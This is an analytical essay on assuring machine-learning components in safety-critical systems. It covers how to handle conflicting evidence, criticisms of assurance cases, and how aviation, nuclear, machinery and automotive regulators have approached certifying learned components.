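Conflicting results are useful because they show that at least one assumption behind them is wrong or that they were about different things. Averaging the results loses that information, and some other ways of combining them are worse. Suppose two investigators examine a collision. One is 99% sure that the lens was dirty and gives a software error 1%. The other is 99% sure that a cable was loose and also gives a software error 1%. Dempster's rule, an older way of combining beliefs, keeps only the explanation that both consider possible, and concludes that a software error is certain. Herd and Burton cite the defence that people apply the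 rule to situations it wasn't meant for. Either way, the investigators should inspect the lens and the cable.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses an existing scheme that sorts doubts about an argument by whether they concern the context it assumes, the evidence, or the inference from evidence to claim. The scheme is a good way to find the source of a conflict.

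Take first a proof that holds while the system fails in the field. Suppose engineers have proved that the small braking network brakes whenever the stopping distance exceeds the gap, and a carriage then hits someone. They can run the inputs from the log through the network and compare them with the proof:

| What the log shows | What was probably wrong |
|---|---|
| The scanner reported a larger gap than there was | The sensor, which the proof never covered |
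| The inputs were outside the region in the proof | The context, because the region was too small |
| The inputs were in the region and the network obeyed the property | The property, for example because it assumed a dry rail |
| The inputs were in the region and the network broke the property | The verifier, or a difference between the proved model and the code on the carriage |

In the first three rows, the proof is still mathematically correct and only the inference from the proof to safety fails, so repeating the proof with a second verifier would not help. The last row is more serious because it casts doubt on every other proof that used the same tools.

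A network can have a high test score and still perform badly for one group. If 800 of the 40,000 tests in Burton and Herd's example involved people in dark grey, and 150 of the 200 failures were among them, the failure rate would be 19% for that group and 0.13% for everyone else. The overall score would still be 99.5% and the adjusted estimate 98.76%, because neither is broken down by group. It is therefore a mistake to use an average to support a claim about every worker.

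Engineers also have to rule out bad luck. A group with two failures in only 40 tests has a failure rate of 5%, ten times the average. A group with an ordinary failure rate would do this badly about 1.7% of the time, but among 50 such groups, there is a better-than-even chance that at least one will. Collecting new pictures for the suspicious group can show whether the weakness is real. If it is, the developer can make separate claims for separate conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) works on this kind of situation-dependent estimate, and Bloomfield and Rushby include small operational design domains among their ways of limiting trust in perception.

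When simulation and real use disagree, the difference may again be due to chance. If the simulator correctly predicts one miss in 500, the carriage would still detect 1,000 people in a row 13% of the time, so such a run gives little reason to doubt the simulator. Three misses in 5,000 real crossings would give a stronger reason if the simulator predicted one in 10,000, because the chance of at least three would then be only 1.4%.

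Engineers can then rebuild the three crossings in the simulator. If the network misses the simulated people too, the images are probably good enough, and the simulated tests probably included too few situations like these. Engineers can correct the estimate by giving those situations more weight. If the network detects the simulated people, the simulator is leaving out something that matters, such as how dark fabric looks under the factory's lamps. Every earlier pass that depended on the same rendering is then weaker evidence.

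A conflict should also change what the system may do. Burton and Herd say that contradictory evidence may require taking the system out of service or restricting its conditions of use until developers have a new argument that accounts for it. Favourable evidence can justify relaxing restrictions, but only after developers have reassessed the case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explores how to update confidence in a safety argument during operation. Its example starts from a component that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in tests, and adds some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data set's quality.

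How much a single failure matters depends on the claim. One miss in 1,000 crossings is consistent with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, but it refutes a claim that the component never fails. Littlewood and Wright say the British nuclear industry would not accept a failure in testing, even if the statistics allowed it. Under that rule, almost no person detector could have sole responsibility for a nuclear safety function.

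### Criticism of assurance cases

Developers usually write their own assurance cases and want the claims to hold, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. The British review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted a related danger, that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar criticism of safety cases for advanced AI models. He argues that such cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that a proper case does collect evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired. In their view, he is describing "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made.

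That reply defends the method as its supporters intend it, but doesn't address how people used it in the Nimrod case. Defeaters and counter-cases are a more practical answer, provided that the people who write them gain nothing from the system's approval. A developer could otherwise invent weak objections and refute them all without strengthening the safety case.

A second criticism is that nobody has shown that assurance cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who support assurance cases, concede that robust evidence is lacking and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The methods in conventional standards have the same weakness, since they also rest largely on professional judgement. Researchers could test part of the question by planting errors in the evidence for a component and comparing how many reviewers find when they use a full assurance case, a full case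 plus a counter-case, or a simple checklist.

Critics also object that confidence figures look more precise than they are. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway have published counterexamples to several methods of calculating them. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these counterexamples, and they give one historical example against relying on numbers and one in favor. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. In the other example, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which a number might have prevented.

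In an earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, and that assessors should look separately at the positive support, the attempts to refute it and the doubts that remain. Numbers are still useful for deciding what to do next. In Burton and Herd's example, the lower bound is 96% or 97%, depending on how someone enters one judgement. Both are below the 98% target, and more tests of the same kind would not fix the problem in either case.

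## What regulators and assessors have accepted so far

The best-documented decision on whether the evidence for a learned component is sufficient comes from American aviation and concerns a function that can do little harm. Most other public cases are trials, proposals or research exercises, which show what assessors ask for but not yet what they will approve.

### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

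The small Collins Aerospace network mentioned earlier replaced a conventional algorithm for a function called Recommended Cruise Level. The pilots decide whether to follow its suggestion, so a poor one would mostly waste fuel. The function is at DAL D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any objectives.

Collins sent the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the data and training process, and test results showing that the trained model met its requirements. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel the company worked with the FAA for over a year. Ford said the goal was to test the certification path, because the function itself was not new.

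The FAA and Collins recorded their agreement in an Issue Paper, a document the FAA uses to settle an unusual certification question with an applicant. The paper sets out a means of compliance, a method the FAA accepts for showing that a rule has been met. This method applies to the network under several of the FAA's minimum standards for equipment. Agreeing on a method does not amount to approving a product, but it lets Collins know what evidence the FAA will accept.

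Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence by type and do not match it to individual objectives. Agreement was possible largely because DO-178C has fewer requirements at level D, with 26 objectives compared with 71 at level A. Level D requires sound high-level requirements, tests that cover them with both normal and abnormal inputs, and a check that the program is compatible with the computer it runs on. It does not require low-level requirements, code reviews or structural coverage, which cause the most trouble for a learned component. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examined the level D objectives for a machine-learning workflow and concluded that developers can satisfy them.

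Collins therefore had a much smaller assurance gap to close than the factory with its carriage. It could also use the old algorithm to generate correct answers for testing. If each answer took a second, a hundred processors would produce 8.6 million test cases in a day, while the factory would have to wait 8,600 years for as many people to cross its rail. If the network stayed within an agreed tolerance on all 8.6 million cases, the zero-failure bound would support a failure rate below about 1 in 2.9 million, provided the inputs resembled those of real flights.

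Ford made two general arguments for networks of this kind. The first is that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. DO-178C requires something close to this at level D, but from level C upwards it also requires engineers to examine the design and the code. His second argument is that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable, but the output can still be wrong; the three-line network, for example, consistently misses the worker in dark grey.

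Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not let Collins do less work. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as a sign of caution, and expect the FAA to hold AI to the same benchmarks as conventional systems until the agency has more experience.

### What level C would add

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a research attempt to meet level C, the next level up from D, with a system that uses a camera to recognise airport signs. No regulator ruled on it. The developers examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, including some on tool qualification. They left out planning, configuration management and writing source code, which machine learning hardly affects.

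They met 14 of the 23 directly. For four others, which concern tests of the executable code, they relied on tests of the trained model. They justified the last five by the architecture, in which two networks of different design do the same job.

Each substitution needs further evidence. Tests of the model apply to the code only if the two give nearly the same outputs, which engineers can check with methods such as the one by Valot and colleagues. Relying on the architecture to replace five objectives is harder to accept, because two vision networks can share weaknesses. Without direct evidence of how the second network performs on inputs the first gets wrong, adding it is a weak replacement for those objectives.

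Researchers have also looked at level A. In an FAA-funded report on a runway alignment system, Paul and colleagues base their argument on the Overarching Properties instead of DO-178C's objectives. The report is a study of method, and the FAA has not approved such a system based on it.

### EASA's limits and its proposed rules

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components are all below DAL B and trained offline on labelled data. It set these limits because aviation has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted techniques for assuring it at DAL A or B.

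EASA also does not let developers lower a learned component's assurance level simply because the component belongs to a larger system. If a taxiing aid at DAL C includes a neural network that processes camera images, and the safety assessment has also assigned level C to the network, the developer must apply level C to it in full. The assessment could apparently still justify a lower level in some other way, such as with an independent conventional monitor.

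A second scale describes how much the human does. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, Level 2 covers teams of people and AI, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. The cruise-level network would be low on both scales. A network that only shows pilots their height above the ground would also be low on the second scale, but it could have a high DAL because in fog they might not notice a wrong figure.

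EASA's guidance includes conditions that DO-178C doesn't. Engineers and auditors must be able to find out why the model behaves as it does, and pilots must get enough explanation to judge its output. The system must record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations. If the developer changes the computer that runs the model, an analysis must show which objectives need reassessing. Where nobody can fully explain the model, EASA expects extra safety measures.

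One explanation technique, the heatmap, marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. It could have exposed the classifier that took snow as evidence of a bear. It is less useful for finding cases where a system failed to detect a worker, because an engineer first has to know which picture to look at.

While the rules are being prepared, EASA handles applications through special conditions and Certification Review Items, which serve much the same purpose as the FAA's Issue Papers. Several manufacturers have applied this way, and in September 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that early in 2026 the agency might certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft, with continuous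 safety assessment once it was in service.

This is only a forecast, though. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a September 2026 account of the agency's AI work, mentions no such approval. Still, if EASA requires continuous assessment in service as planned, it is treating the evidence available before approval as incomplete.

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

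The June 2026 concept paper gives guidance on Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. The regulations proposed in November do not cover these.

### Cases first or rules first

The FAA started later than EASA and works in the opposite order. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, then published a roadmap in 2024. Under the roadmap, applicants use the existing certification process except where it is clearly inadequate, and the FAA settles the rest case by case. It wants to start with fixed models in minor functions, and sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as opportunities to gain experience.

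This way, the FAA learns from a real component with real evidence. But an Issue Paper applies to only one project, and other developers learn only what the parties publish. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both regulators publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI. EASA's route gives every developer the same list of objectives in advance. However, EASA had few finished projects to learn from when it wrote the list, so an objective such as quantifiable generalisation bounds can turn out to be barely achievable in the form it intended.

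The regulators also differ over what evidence they want. Both are helping to write ED-324/ARP6983, the draft aerospace standard for machine learning, but the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process and has too little on the finished component. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and then prove that the deployed system meets them. The examples in the table are invented.

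| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruise-level network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the development data | Within 1,000 feet of the old algorithm |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The altitude it suggests for an overweight aircraft |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Average extra fuel on new flights |
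| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 95% interval for the extra fuel |
| Sensitivity | Change in output after a small change in input | Effect of one knot more headwind |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values | Data for every band of weight and temperature |

The list addresses the objection that a good process can produce a bad network. It suits a function with a few numerical inputs because engineers can specify each input's valid range and cover it with data, which nobody can do for a camera image.

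Under this definition of behaviour, the network's failure to detect a worker in dark grey would count as "intended" behaviour with a large error, because that worker is inside the carriage's operational design domain. An applicant would still need separate error limits for separate groups, and the data records to know which groups the tests included. Evidence about the finished component therefore can't fully replace evidence about the process.

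EASA's main worry about ED-324 is timing, since it wants to use the standard in its own rules. For now, the regulators agree on the standard's upper limit of DAL C. The first issue stops there because the working group, which includes both regulators, could not agree on guidance for DAL A and B.

Until U.S. and European regulators share a standard, a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They suggest joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which each regulator can accept the other's findings.

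### Weld inspection and nuclear waste in Britain

British nuclear regulators ran a second sandbox between September 2025 and March 2026, with more detailed proposals from industry. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that the participants found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. The report says that it is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application.

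Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C have proposed using AI to screen X-ray images of welds. A radiographer now examines the images for defects, such as pores and lack of fusion, that could let radioactive material leak. Under the proposal, one network would sort the images into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would decide which defects need action. The radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the rest.

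The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects, shown with 95% confidence. This is the current industry standard, so the developers have a measured benchmark for equivalence, which the software standards don't provide. The smallest test that can meet the target uses 29 defects and allows no misses, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, just under 0.05. A test that allows one miss needs 46 defects.

This is a modest amount of testing, but the target doesn't limit false alarms or set a detection rate for each type of defect. A network that flagged every image would pass, since it would never miss a defect. The developers plan to train and test the networks only on images of defects, so their test could not measure how often the networks flag sound welds. A network could also detect 90% of defects by finding every pore but no lack of fusion, if one defect in ten were a lack of fusion. Separate targets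 for each type of defect would prevent this, though good manufacturing makes defects scarce. The participants discussed using synthetic images or data from other applications to make up for the shortage in training.

The radiographer's sample helps detect when the networks have become much worse, but it rarely catches an individual missed defect. Suppose 10,000 images include 100 actionable defects and the networks miss 10 of them. A radiographer who checks one in twenty cleared images and never makes a mistake will find, on average, 0.5 of those 10 defects. Protection against a missed defect therefore has to come from the plant's other independent safeguards, which the proposal also relies on.

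The other use case concerned radioactive waste. In one application, a network would pick out particular items for sorting, and a conventional gamma detector would then check their radioactivity. The network's detection performance is about 80% so far. Staff now do the job by eye, with gamma checks, and have sent no items to the wrong category. The aim is to work faster while still making no such errors.

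"No errors so far" is hard to use as a target until someone counts the items sorted. If staff have sorted 3,000 items without error, their record supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and the new system would need an equally long record to match it. The gamma detector can compensate for a weak network only if it also measures the items the network misses. If it measures only the items the network flags, it can correct false alarms but not misses.

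ONR would expect strict controls in early operation, which operators could relax as they learn how often the AI is wrong. Moving a network to a new application would mean reassessing its assurance case, even if the task looked much the same.

### Safety components for machines

The carriage would come under EU machinery law if the factory were in the EU. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manufacturer would get such a component approved, but does not report a product that has completed the procedure. Two of the paper's four authors work for the sensor maker ifm.

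The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For safety components that use machine learning, it requires an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has authorised for this work. The manufacturer can choose between three routes:

- The notified body examines a sample of the product and its documents, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches the sample.
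- It assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system.
- It examines each individual unit.

Examining a sample suits a frozen network because every copy has the same weights. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the notified body can also ask for access to the data and the model and request more evidence. If the results are inadequate, it can require retraining, after which the tests would have to start again.

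The Machinery Regulation refers to components with "self-evolving behaviour", which neither law defines. The term could mean any component that acquired its behaviour through training, or only one that keeps learning in use. On the second reading, the carriage's frozen network would fall outside the category that needs a notified body.

Notified bodies also lack an accepted method for assessing AI, according to Locherer and colleagues, and too few may be qualified to do it. The usual sensor tests show why assessing AI is difficult. An assessor may place a black cylinder in front of a person-detecting sensor to check that it detects dark objects. The cylinder is a reasonable stand-in for a dark trouser leg when the sensor is conventional. But a developer could train a network on pictures of black cylinders until it recognised them perfectly, and the network might still miss a dark trouser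 leg.

They suggest, among other remedies, a representative data set that the certifying body keeps secret. This would be an improvement, provided the body uses each set only once, as with any held-out test. Each attempt to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 would then require paying for pictures of 2,995 new people.

Their main proposal is an assurance case with claims precise enough to measure, both before approval and in use. For a person detector, they suggest an alarm if the network misses someone in more than, for example, five pictures in a row. At ten pictures a second, a carriage travelling at 2 metres per second covers a metre during five pictures, so the alarm would come too late to trigger braking. It is meant to warn that a claim in the case may be false, and it needs another sensor or a person to notice the misses. They acknowledge that small companies may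 struggle with the cost of the tools and processes behind an assurance case, which neither EU law requires.

### Automated driving

Car regulators have approved systems without making a separate decision on the neural networks inside them. The first UN regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157, came into force in January 2021 and covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Germany's vehicle authority granted the first approval to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021, for speeds up to 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the regulation's limit to 130 km/h.

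This kind of approval is a judgement about equivalent risk. It covers the sensors, the conventional code and the handover to the driver together, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. A manufacturer can't use it to show that the same camera network would be safe on a city street, where detecting pedestrians matters far more.

### How far the accepted cases reach

In both the aviation and nuclear cases, the models are fixed before use and do one narrow task. A person or a conventional system is usually in place to stop a wrong answer from causing harm. The more advanced proposals also include a way to determine the right answer, using either an older algorithm or welds with known defects.

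These features make assurance easier, and they become rarer at higher levels. The table gives the usual limits for failures of aircraft functions, and the failure-free flying needed to support each limit with 95% confidence. The limits apply to the whole function, not to its software alone. The last column assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| DAL | Limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 100 aircraft |
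|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

An airline could check the safety claim against operating experience within a week at level D, but at level B this would take longer than the lifetime of the aircraft. The assessor would therefore have to rely on evidence about the design at level B. The Collins agreement is not a precedent for relying on such evidence, because level D requires hardly any of it.

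The functions that manufacturers want next are also harder to test. According to Evans, the air taxi developer Joby Aviation uses machine learning for three functions in its autonomous flight system: terrain awareness, obstacle detection and navigation without GPS. Engineers can check terrain awareness against surveyed maps, and navigation against GPS wherever there is a signal. Obstacle detection has no comparable reference, because maps don't show birds or other aircraft. Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection algorithms. Even if it had saved 17,000 of them for testing and the system had detected every aircraft, the result would only support a claim that the system misses no more than about 1 in 5,700 encounters.
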